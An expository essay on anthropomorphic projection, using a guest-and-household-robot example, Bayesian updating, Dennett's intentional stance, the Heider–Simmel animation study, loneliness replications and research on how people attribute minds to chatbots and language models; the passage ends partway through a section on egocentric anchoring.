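# Anthropomorphic projection: how people read human minds into unfamiliar agents, and what a little evidence does to the reading

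## What anthropomorphic projection is

Anthropomorphism, from the Greek for "human form", means attributing human characteristics, motives or mental states to something that is not human. People do it to gods, animals, computers and even genes. Objections to the habit are ancient. As the primatologist Frans de Waal recounts in *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), the philosopher Xenophanes complained that Homer's gods behaved like people, and joked that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses.

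Researchers disagree about whether the word "anthropomorphism" should imply a mistake. *On seeing human* (2007), a psychology paper, uses it neutrally for any case in which someone gives a nonhuman agent humanlike traits, intentions or emotions. In animal research, according to Andrews's *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2011), it usually means attributing *uniquely* human mental characteristics to animals, which makes every instance false. Andrews objects that critics accuse others of anthropomorphism before anyone has checked whether other species lack the trait. The neutral sense leaves that question open, so it is better for asking when treating an agent as humanlike predicts its behavior well. Anthropomorphism also differs from animism, the attribution of life or spirit. As Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, someone can regard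 a river as alive without giving it a human psychology.

Projection means predicting an unfamiliar agent by carrying over what one knows about a familiar one. The economists He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) name two kinds in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. Anthropomorphic projection is assuming that the agent resembles people in general more than it does. Self-projection is assuming that it shares one's own preferences, beliefs or knowledge.

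### A guest and a robot

Suppose Ines is staying alone in a friend's flat with a household robot of a kind she has never encountered. She leaves a half-drunk mug of tea on the table and goes into the next room to take a phone call. How long will the robot leave the mug there? Suppose most people would clear away an abandoned mug after about 60 minutes, and Ines, who drinks slowly, would wait 120. The robot clears any cup that has not moved for 10 minutes.

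If Ines guesses 60 minutes, she has put an ordinary person in the robot's place. If she guesses 120, she has put herself there. Most real guesses would be mixtures, and He and colleagues have a formula for the mixture. They wrote it for AI systems that choose on a user's behalf, but it fits the robot well enough:

predicted choice = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (the machine's departure from the average human choice)

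Both ρ (rho) and r lie between 0 and 1. A higher ρ means more self-projection. The value of r is the share of the machine's actual departure from the human average that the predictor anticipates, so a *lower* r means more anthropomorphic projection. The robot's departure is 10 − 60, or −50 minutes. If Ines has a ρ of 0.5 and an r of 0.2, her guess is 60 + 30 − 10 = 80 minutes. To get the right answer, 10 minutes, she would need a ρ of 0 and an r of 1.

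Self-projection cancels out in the mean of many guests' guesses, because slow drinkers guess too high and people who wash up at once guess too low. The anthropomorphic error remains in the mean, because it shifts everyone's guess towards the same human average. To detect self-projection, a researcher therefore has to compare each person's guess with that person's own choice.

### Capacities, aims and competence

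The question about the mug concerns the robot's aims and preferences, or what it is set to bring about. Ines might instead have wondered about its capacities, such as whether it can plan ahead or whether it minds being shouted at. She might also have wondered about its competence, or what it will get right, such as whether it can wash a wine glass without breaking it. She could be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others, since a machine might plan superbly for an end that no person has ever had.

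Researchers have studied capacities the most. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes a study in which Heather Gray and colleagues asked 2,399 people to compare pairs of characters on mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions, "experience", which includes hunger, fear, pain and joy, and "agency", which includes planning, memory and self-control. People can rate an agent high on one dimension and low on the other. They may credit a robot with complex goals but little capacity for pain, and a baby with the reverse, as Theriault and Young (2014) explain in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that there are exactly two dimensions.

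A more recent study found three groups of capacities when people rated language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to rate these systems on 40 capacities, using a seven-point scale. Cognitive capacities such as reasoning averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones, such as feeling tired, 1.12, so people did not attribute a whole human mind to the systems at once. Participants who had first watched a video of under five minutes presenting language models as companions gave higher ratings than the rest for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). These increases of about half a point were modest, and the emotional ratings stayed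 near the bottom of the scale. But the overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had referred to, which suggests that viewers had inferred things about the systems that nobody had told them.

Competence is hard to judge because an observer sees only performances. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. If the robot drops a wine glass, it may be unable to handle glasses, or that glass may have been greasy. Success is ambiguous too, since a student who cheats can get the right answers without knowing the subject.

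### How evidence ought to move the guess

All three kinds of attribution work in roughly the same way. A cue, such as the robot's camera turning towards Ines when she speaks, suggests that the robot has a mind. Ines then uses a human or personal template to make a first guess about what the robot is like, and revises that guess to some extent as she gets evidence.

In probability theory, Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The prior is what someone believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is what they believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. When beliefs are expressed as odds, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

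Ines has two hypotheses about the robot. Either it clears things away once somebody has finished with them, as a considerate housemate would, or it runs on a timer. Because it has a camera and a friendly voice, she favors the housemate hypothesis at odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. On the first evening, the robot takes away her dirty plate half an hour after dinner. She is charmed, but this doesn't help her choose between the hypotheses, because a timer would have produced the same result. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds stay at 4 to 1.

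She returns from the phone call after fifteen minutes to find the mug gone, with the tea still warm. She reckons a considerate housemate would do that one time in ten, and a robot on a timer nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 9, so the odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 9, and the probability that she is dealing with something like a housemate falls from 80% to about 31%.

The plate and the mug differ only in how well they separate the hypotheses, which people easily forget when a machine does something endearing. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Andrews quotes, says people who study animals should likewise favour neither the humanlike reading nor its denial until they have observations that discriminate between the two. The rule doesn't cover where the 4 to 1 should have come from. It takes a separate calculation to work out how much one may infer about other minds from having a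 single mind of one's own.

### Mental terms as a shorthand

By the second day Ines is telling her friend that the robot "thinks I've finished" whenever she puts down a cup. She can say this without believing that it has thoughts. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to describe three ways of predicting a complex object. Someone taking the physical stance works from the state of the computer's parts and the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice. Someone taking the design stance assumes that each part will do its job and works through the program. When the program is too complex for that, a person can take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and goals, working out the most rational move, and expecting the machine to make it.

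Dennett insisted that adopting the intentional stance does not settle whether the machine really has a mind. The calculation is the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". The choice of stance is practical, because a player facing the computer does best with the intentional stance and a repairman does best with the physical one. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, has since proposed the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" for language models. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as though it believed it, which leaves open whether it has real beliefs.

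Dennett considered whether the shorthand attributes human traits to the agent anyway. He imagined a planet whose inhabitants could be however different from us you like. An observer could still predict their behavior by working out what they need to survive and multiply, then assuming that they act sensibly on what they perceive. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from the human case, not human tastes and foibles.

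Whether the intentional stance is innocent depends on where the goals come from, though. The stance assumes that an agent has certain information and wants certain things, and so will do the sensible thing, but the observer has to supply the details. On Dennett's planet the observer draws them from the creatures' needs. Ines, who knows nothing about how the robot was built, is likely to draw them from people. "It thinks I've finished" is harmless, because the robot does treat a motionless cup as a finished one. "It thinks I've finished and it's trying to be polite" adds a human motive, which implies that the robot will apologise and leave the next cup alone for longer, as a polite housemate would.

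People can also keep reading a human mind into an agent after that reading has failed. Dennett observed that when someone acts against expectation, we first adjust what we suppose they knew or wanted (he can't have heard, she can't have seen) and only much later doubt that they are rational at all. This is usually wise with people. But Ines can do the same with the robot, explaining away the warm tea by supposing that it failed to notice the steam, and the next cup in some other way. Each adjustment is reasonable on its own. But once she has adjusted the housemate hypothesis enough to fit anything the robot does, every likelihood ratio drifts towards 1, and new evidence no longer changes how much she should believe it.

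### When projection works, and the opposite error

Suppose that the flat had contained the friend's brother instead of a robot. His departure from the average human choice would be small, r would be multiplying something close to zero, and a guess of about 60 minutes would have served Ines well. Carrying over a human template is therefore not an error by definition. The term anthropomorphic projection marks the excess, the part of the assumed resemblance that is not there, and how large the excess is depends on the target. (Self-projection could still have misled her about the brother, if he drinks his tea quickly.)

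De Waal makes the same argument about animals. He holds that when two closely related species behave alike, their mental processes are probably alike too, so interpreting a chimpanzee in human terms deserves more trust than interpreting a bat that way. Even then, the species must be alike in the particular respect being interpreted. A grinning rhesus monkey looks delighted to people, but it is signalling submission. De Waal recommends treating human interpretations as a source of hypotheses to test against what is known about the species.

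He also named the opposite error, anthropodenial, which is blindness to humanlike characteristics in other animals or to animal-like ones in ourselves. For AI, Millière and Rathkopf call the corresponding mistake anthropocentric bias, and they describe two forms of it. In one, an evaluator takes a failure as proof that the system lacks an ability, when something incidental caused the failure. In one comparison of grammatical skill, the human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback, while the language models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. In the other form, the evaluator dismisses a system's success because the system used a nonhuman method. For example, an evaluator might deny that a machine can add because it doesn't carry the one as a schoolchild does, even though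 it has learned a general method of addition.

Ines is at risk of this too. She has concluded from the warm tea that the robot is just a timer. If she rescues her blue mug twice and the robot then starts leaving it alone, she may think that is a coincidence.

### What a language model is

Arguments about both errors are now especially heated over language models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that a language model is an artificial neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers repeatedly show it examples, measure its error, and adjust the connections slightly to reduce that error, rather than writing its rules by hand.

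In the first stage, pre-training, a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words in total. Given "To be or not to", the model should assign a high probability to "be". It produces longer passages by adding a predicted token to the text and then predicting the next one from the extended text. After pre-training, the model can continue text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

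The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on selected examples of requests and good replies, then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. For models that reason at length before answering, they add training on problems in formal subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reward correct ones.

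This history gives reasons both to expect a resemblance to people and to doubt one. The training text is overwhelmingly human, and human raters shaped the model's manners, but the model learned from far more words than any child hears, by a method no child uses. Still, the training task doesn't rule out a resemblance. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason. The argument leaves out post-training, and a training task doesn't fully describe what the resulting system can do. Finding out what it can do requires studying the trained model.

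## What makes people see a human-like mind

Ines took the household robot for something like a housemate because it had a camera and a friendly voice, and most people need even less evidence than that to see a human-like mind.

### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) got people to see human-like minds in cardboard shapes. They filmed a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc on a glass plate, moving them slightly between frames so that the shapes appear to move by themselves. The only other figure is a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. In the film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, the large triangle goes into the rectangle and comes out again. The two triangles collide several times while the disc moves inside, and the large triangle goes in after it. Eventually the small triangle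 and the disc leave the screen together, and the large triangle strikes the walls of the rectangle until they break.

Thirty-four female undergraduates watched the film twice and wrote down what had happened. Only one described it in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. The other 33 described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one, a man goes to meet a girl, finds that she has brought another man, and ends up too "blinded by rage and frustration" to open his own door.

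Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of people they were. The answers can't show whether these students would have seen people without being told to, but the students agreed surprisingly closely about the characters. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Three-quarters thought the disc timid or dependent, and 33 of the 36 said it had gone into the house to hide or escape the fight.

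Viewers agreed largely because of the timing and direction of the movements. If the large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops, and the small one then sets off in the same direction, viewers see the large one hit the small one. When Heider and Simmel ran the film backwards for a third group of 44, the small triangle seemed to be hitting the large one. The door moves only when a shape is touching it, so viewers always saw the shapes pushing or pulling the door.

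Other movements are ambiguous. When two shapes move in single file, the second could be chasing the first or being led by it, and viewers decided which based on what they already thought of the characters. Heider and Simmel compared this to seeing two animals run through high grass. An observer would assume that a dog behind a rabbit is chasing it, but that a small rabbit behind a big one is following. The film had no clear plot when shown backwards, and viewers' stories about it varied widely. One student saw a prisoner escaping his executioner, another parents quarrelling over a child.

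Very little evidence can therefore persuade people that there are agents on the screen, and they supply much of the story themselves. A writer in The Psychologist has shown the film to thousands of people in classes and lectures, and has heard it described as a love triangle, as domestic violence, and as the story of a harmless oaf pestered by tiny invaders. Not everyone sees agents in every animation. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* describes a brain-imaging study in which some viewers called an animation social and others called the same one non-social.

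### The three-factor theory

Heider and Simmel worked out which movements suggest a person. In *On seeing human*, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo asked instead why somebody might treat a car as a stubborn old friend one day and as a heap of metal the next. They proposed that anthropomorphism depends on one kind of knowledge and two motives.

Epley and colleagues call one factor "elicited agent knowledge", meaning what the observer knows about human beings, herself included. They expect people to anthropomorphise more when this knowledge comes to mind easily and seems to apply. People should therefore be more likely to see a human-like mind in something that looks or moves like a person. Young children should anthropomorphise more than adults, because they learn about people before they learn much about other agents. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, in *Making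 Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), cite research that supports this and add that the habit subsides as children learn what other agents are like.

Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Someone who badly wants to know what an agent will do next needs a model of it, and a model of humans is always available. So the theory predicts more anthropomorphism when an agent is baffling or when the observer has a stake in its behaviour. Waytz and colleagues add that the thing must be able to bring a person to mind. A baffling tax bill doesn't, so even someone desperate to understand it probably won't anthropomorphize it.

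Sociality motivation is the desire for company. A person who lacks human contact may treat a pet, a gadget or a god as a substitute companion, so we would expect lonely people to anthropomorphise more.

Only the knowledge factor has much to do with evidence. If something looks or moves like a person, that is some reason, though often a weak one, to think it resembles people in other ways. But Ines's loneliness and her wish to predict the robot are facts about her. They don't make the robot any more likely to be like a housemate, so if they change her estimate, they distort it.

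### Unpredictable machines

Waytz and colleagues tested the effectance prediction in five studies, then ran a sixth to see whether anthropomorphising satisfies the wish to understand. They first asked students about their own computers. The more often a student's computer went wrong, the more it seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or to behave as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). One possible explanation is that people who know little about computers may have more trouble with them and also find them more mysterious.

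In the next study, the researchers varied how they described the same machines. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. Everyone then rated how much each gadget seemed to have a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. While lying in a brain scanner, another 23 people read much the same descriptions and rated whether each gadget had a mind of its own.

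In the fourth study, 55 visitors to a Chicago science museum put ten yes-or-no questions to what they took to be the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The computer answered at random, giving some visitors five yeses and five noes, and others eight of one answer and two of the other. In the fifth study, 63 people watched six clips of a robot called R1 that stopped before the action finished. One group had to predict the endings and earned a dollar for each correct answer, while the other only read the two possible endings.

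| Experiment | What differed | Scale | Average rating of humanlike mind | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets | Unpredictable or predictable description | 1–7 | 2.02 against 1.69 | d = 1.03 |
| Gadgets, in a scanner | Unpredictable or predictable description | 1–5 | 2.73 against 1.58 | d = 1.36 |
| Asimo | Evenly mixed answers, or mostly yes, or mostly no | 1–5 | 1.87 against 1.57 (yes) and 1.26 (no) | r = 0.34 |
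| R1 | Paid to predict, or not asked to | 1–7 | 2.20 against 1.65 | d = 0.56 |

All four results went in the direction the theory predicts, though the mixed answers from Asimo did not differ reliably from the mostly-yes ones. The effect size d should express the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the ratings are. The figure of 1.03 for the gadgets overstates the effect, since a gap of 0.33 points is only about a third of the standard deviation of those ratings. Every average is also below the midpoint of its scale. People leaned a little further towards seeing an alarm clock as conscious when they couldn't tell what it would do, but they had not decided that it was.

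Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people which kind of movement is more typical of a human, and 62% chose predictable movement. This weakens the objection that people think of humans as unpredictable, so an unpredictable gadget simply reminds them of one. A more serious objection is that the participants were reasoning well. Simple machines usually do the same thing every time, so a machine that doesn't is less likely to be simple.

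The R1 experiment avoids both objections, because everyone saw the same clips and only the reason for caring about them varied. But the paid group also rated the robot slightly higher on traits such as efficiency, and the researchers couldn't show that payment had raised the ratings of mental traits more than those of other traits.

The scanner study tested whether "a mind of its own" is just a figure of speech. When people rated unpredictable gadgets, they showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds. The scans are suggestive at best, because that region is also involved in processing rewards and prediction errors, as Waytz and colleagues acknowledge. Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020), in *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, also note that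 studies of anthropomorphism have often found activity in a different region, the amygdala.

Harris and colleagues also found that explaining and predicting behaviour affect anthropomorphism differently, which complicates the idea of effectance motivation because it treats the two as one. They showed people films in which one shape helped or hindered another. When explaining what had happened, people anthropomorphised more if the behaviour was harmful, but when predicting what would happen next, they anthropomorphised more if it was helpful.

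In their sixth study, Waytz and colleagues tested whether thinking of something in human terms makes people feel that they understand it. They showed 42 people videos of a puppy, an expressive robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and told each person to describe two of these in human terms and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt that they understood and could predict the humanised pair better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nobody had to make a prediction, so the study measured only their confidence. The difference may also partly reflect how awkward it is to describe a puppy as a behaviourist would. In the Asimo experiment, where nobody had told the visitors how to think about the robot, those who got the mixed answers saw more of a mind in it but did not feel that they understood it better.

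If these results hold up, scarce or confusing evidence can strengthen the human reading when it should weaken that reading or leave it unchanged. Asimo's answers had nothing to do with the visitors' questions, so they revealed nothing about what the robot thought or wanted. Yet the visitors who got the least predictable answers were the most likely to attribute thoughts and wants to it. Suppose the household robot starts clearing mugs after two minutes one day and three hours the next. Ines should become less confident that it runs on a timer, but she has no new reason to think it is acting like a considerate housemate, who wouldn't behave that way either. The experiments suggest that she may decide the robot has moods. If she then feels she understands it, she has less reason to look for the real cause, which might be a faulty sensor.

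### Loneliness

The evidence for sociality motivation is weaker. Epley and colleagues reported the original experiments in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). Chronically lonely people anthropomorphised gadgets more than others did. People the researchers had made to feel lonely described their pets as more humanlike and believed more strongly in supernatural agents such as God.

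In an early replication with a considerably larger sample than the original study's, lonelier participants again gave gadgets more human traits. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes the experiment, in which people thought about either someone close to them or an acquaintance, then rated four gadgets. Thinking about a loved one reduced the effect.

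Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) later ran a stricter test, reported in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. They questioned 885 Americans about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphised more. The study was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, which makes it hard to adjust the analysis to get a positive result. In the editor's summary, *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Chambers (2024) calls the study broadly a non-replication. He adds that other studies since 2008 had given mixed results, particularly those that tried to induce loneliness.

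The failure has problems too. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, a response to the editor and reviewer, the replicators wrote that many answers sat at the very bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation for loneliness to explain. Their various measures of anthropomorphism were also only weakly related to one another, so the measures may not have captured a single tendency. And they had kept the gadgets from 2008, which may seem less remarkable now. (They pointed out that if they had updated the gadgets, critics could have said it was no longer a replication.)

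In another study of 217 adults, *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, lonelier participants reported more anthropomorphism in their present lives. Contrary to the theory, however, those with more social ties reported more of it overall, apparently because they remembered doing more of it as children. Loneliness may well have some effect, but it isn't a reliable way to predict who will befriend a chatbot.

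The same replication gave stronger support for effectance motivation. Xiao and colleagues found that the less control people thought they would have over a gadget, the more they anthropomorphised it. This is only a correlation, but it comes from a far larger sample than any of the experiments on unpredictability, and from a different research team.

### Machines that talk

A chatbot has no visible body, but its replies can suggest a mind, as movement alone did for Heider and Simmel's shapes. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that found keywords in what a user typed and rearranged the user's words into a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. A user who typed that she was unhappy might get a reply asking how long she had been unhappy, although the program did not understand the word. Weizenbaum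 later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. She may just have been embarrassed to have her boss reading over her shoulder, but if she did respond to ELIZA as a confidant, she did so despite knowing where it came from.

Language may be an especially strong cue. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, cites studies in which infants too young to speak often treat the ability to communicate as a better sign of an agent than looking like one. She suggests that this is because communication only makes sense between agents. Until recently, only people could hold a conversation, so it was safe to infer a human mind from one. Language models produce conversation in a different way, but the inference still feels safe.

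Reinecke cites a survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in 2024, in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of phenomenal consciousness to ChatGPT. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. The 67% includes anyone who thought ChatGPT had even a faint glimmer of experience, so it is compatible with the very low average ratings for emotions that Chen and colleagues obtained. Participants were also judging the ChatGPT of that time, which was much weaker than today's.

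In another survey that Reinecke describes, people attributed more humanlike qualities to ChatGPT after reading transcripts of its conversations, and the effect was especially strong among frequent users. This seems to conflict with the three-factor theory, in which knowledge of an agent should gradually displace the human template, but people who use ChatGPT every day learn what its replies are like and very little about how it works. Perhaps, too, people who see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy using it more and so use it more often.

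A more recent experiment tried to separate the effect of a chatbot's manner from that of its ability. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them students, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. The other 57 chatted with versions that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated each version on seven-point scales.

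Warmth made the chatbot seem more human. Going from minimal to medium warmth raised its human-likeness rating by about 1.0 point, and going from minimal to maximal raised it by 1.3. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, though participants clearly noticed the difference in competence, because going from minimal to maximal raised their trust in the chatbot by 2.3 points. This makes the null result stronger evidence than it would normally be with only 58 people. Warmth raised trust by only 0.6. So people can trust a capable but curt assistant more than a friendly but incompetent one, even though the friendly one seems more human.

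Both kinds of empathy also raised ratings of human-likeness, by between a third and half a point. Increasing warmth or empathy from the medium level to the maximum added little. Kadambi and colleagues report that personal subjects such as relationship advice amplified the effects, but in their main analysis the topic explained little, and no two topics differed reliably.

The result fits how people saw a human-like mind in ELIZA, a program that gave attentive replies but knew nothing. It also means people may be slow to see a mind in a brusque system that has one. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which draws on a survey of attitudes to AI, warns designers against crediting AI with either too much experience or too little.

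### Human words for machines

Critics of the AI industry often argue that when journalists say a model "thinks" or "hallucinates", they lead readers to expect something that thinks. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems (the software that suggests what to watch or buy) and edited each into two versions with the same content. For instance, one version says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other says that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

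American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. Hou and colleagues analysed 815 responses, 718 of them from people who had read one of these versions. The other 97 came from people who had read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers included to check that a single sitting could change anyone's mind.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratios in the mug example but compare how well two hypotheses predict a whole set of results. When they combined the data for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect, and one was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no effect, five were inconclusive and one weakly favoured an effect. The articles about catastrophe, however, did make readers more negative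 about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing.

This doesn't show that anthropomorphic language has no effect. People encounter it every day for years, and a study done in one sitting can't measure the effect of that exposure. More importantly, Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, safety, control and blame, not about whether an AI system has thoughts or feelings. Chen and colleagues did ask about thoughts and feelings in their experiment with the companion video, and the ratings rose. But that video also changed what viewers learned about the systems' role, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the phrasing. An article about how models "think" might make a reader more willing to credit them with thoughts without changing her opinion about whether one will replace her doctor.

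## How people use themselves as the first guess

Once a cue has led Ines to believe that the robot has a mind, she still has to guess what is in it, such as whether it thinks a half-drunk mug is finished. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people make such guesses. They developed both to explain how people read one another, so nearly all the experiments test guesses about other people's minds.

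### Running one's own mind or applying a theory

According to the theory account, people predict what others will do from a rough theory of how minds work. Saxe (2005), in *Against Simulation*, compares this theory to everyday physics, which people build from observation, inference and instruction, possibly starting with some innate concepts. Someone might learn that tired people are short-tempered much as they learn that heavy things are hard to stop. A stereotype is a small theory about one category of people, such as the belief that students leave mugs lying about.

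According to the simulation account, people can predict others without a theory of how minds work. Ines imagines being in someone else's position, lets her own mind respond, and expects the other person to respond in the same way. In the stronger versions, she doesn't even need the concept of a belief. The reasoning, as Mitchell (2005) explains it, is that nobody has direct access to another person's mind, but everyone has constant first-hand experience of a very similar one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that evolution favoured this shortcut because the minds our ancestors had to predict were all human. If Ines simulates the robot, though, her own thirst and manners affect her prediction, whether or not the robot has anything like them.

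The simulation and theory accounts both predict that people will often be right about each other, so Saxe argued against simulation from the cases where they are wrong. If shoppers offered a row of identical socks tend to pick the pair on the right, a person who predicts their choice by simulation should get it right, because her own mind has the same quirk. A person who relies on a theory will miss the quirk unless her theory includes it, and she may also expect quirks that nobody has. Saxe holds that people's actual mistakes about other minds look like products of a faulty theory. A defender of simulation can reply that a person who mispredicts the shoppers simulated them properly but from the wrong input, since imagining a row of socks is not the same as standing in front of one. That reply is hard to rule out, but using it to explain every error makes simulation very hard to test.

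Brain imaging hasn't settled the matter either. *The social brain* describes a study in which people learned about a liberal and a conservative and then predicted their attitudes, such as whether each would enjoy having a roommate from another country. Participants' brain activity differed depending on whether the person was similar to them. This suggests that people think about similar and dissimilar others differently, but it doesn't show that they simulate the similar ones.

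Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, tried to separate the two accounts more directly. Participants predicted which of two colours a student or a retiree would like better. The pairs were either two shades of one colour, such as green, or two different colours, such as green and blue. People have concepts, and so potentially theories, about who prefers blue to green. They have hardly any about who prefers one green to another, so they should have to imagine seeing the two shades. Regions along the midline of the brain, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, were more active when participants thought about the student, who was more like them. But the kind of colour pair made no difference to this activity, which is evidence against interpreting it as a sign of simulation.

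### Anchoring and adjustment

People may well use both methods in turn. Nicholas Epley, who later helped develop the three-factor theory, proposed this with Keysar and other colleagues in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004). They argued that a person starts from her own view, much as the simulation account says, and then corrects it using her ideas about how other people differ from her, which requires some theory. This is a case of anchoring and adjustment, which means starting from a first value and moving away from it, typically not far enough.

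In their model, people adjust their first guess in jumps. Ines would leave the mug for 120 minutes, so she starts there. She thinks a robot is quicker than she is, and that anything from 20 to 90 minutes is plausible. She rejects 120, then 105, and stops at 90. Another guest, who clears his own cups after 5 minutes, works upwards from there and stops at 20. Their guesses are 70 minutes apart, even though each would have accepted the other's as plausible.

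The model also implies that people with less evidence adjust their first guess less, because their range of plausible answers is likely to be wider and they reach it sooner. If Ines knew so little about robots that any figure from 5 to 115 minutes seemed plausible, she would stop at 115, almost where she began.

Epley and colleagues tested the model on ambiguous messages. Seventy students read twelve short stories about a man called Tom and heard a message he had left on an answering machine. In one, Tom tells his friend Steve that Steve has to see a comedian himself "to believe how hilarious he really is". Some students had read that Tom loved the show, others that he found the comedian arrogant and tedious. Steve knows neither version, so the version a student read should not affect their prediction of how he will take the message.

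The students' predictions did depend on whether the experiences had been good or bad. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students who judged what Tom actually meant averaged 0.61 after the bad experiences and −0.52 after the good ones, a gap of 1.13. Students who predicted the listener's interpretation averaged 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. Fully allowing for the listener's ignorance would have eliminated the gap, but the students reduced it by slightly less than half.

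That result fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler one in which people blend their own view with other information in a single step. If people instead move away from their own view in a series of jumps, answers far from it should take longer than answers close to it, and people in a hurry should stop too soon. In a second experiment, 96 students said whether a listener would hear sarcasm, and half of them had three seconds to decide. The hurried students expected sarcasm to come across in 66% of the messages when they had read the bad version and 28% when they had read the good one. For the unhurried students, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. Hurried students also took longer to answer that a listener would disagree with their own reading (1,013 milliseconds on average) than that the listener would share it (820).

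Effort can remove the bias, at least in an easy case, and a financial incentive seems to reduce it. Epley and colleagues told 61 students leaving a dining hall which of two drinks was Coke and which was Pepsi, then had them taste both. Most were sure they could taste the difference. They then estimated how many people could identify the drinks without being told. In an earlier group of 32, 50% had done so, which is what guessing would produce. Students with no incentive estimated 64.8%, while those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate said 54.4%.

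A fourth experiment is less convincing. Students listened to a Queen song played backwards. Most of those who knew which hidden phrase to listen for heard it, and none of the others did. The researchers then had the students nod or shake their heads while estimating how many uninformed peers would hear the phrase. They expected nodding to make people accept a possible answer sooner. Students who nodded gave estimates closer to their own experience, but there were only 53 students, the overall pattern only just reached statistical significance, and the effect of nodding was not significant in either group alone.

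The last experiment tested the claim about where people stop. Seventy-eight students read about more of Tom's messages, this time emails. Some estimated how many people in a hundred would take each one as sincere. Others gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible.

| Story the students had read | Plausible range (no time pressure) | Estimate, unhurried | Estimate, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
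| Tom had a bad experience | 59–73% | 61% | 44% |
| Tom had a good experience | 64–78% | 78% | 83% |

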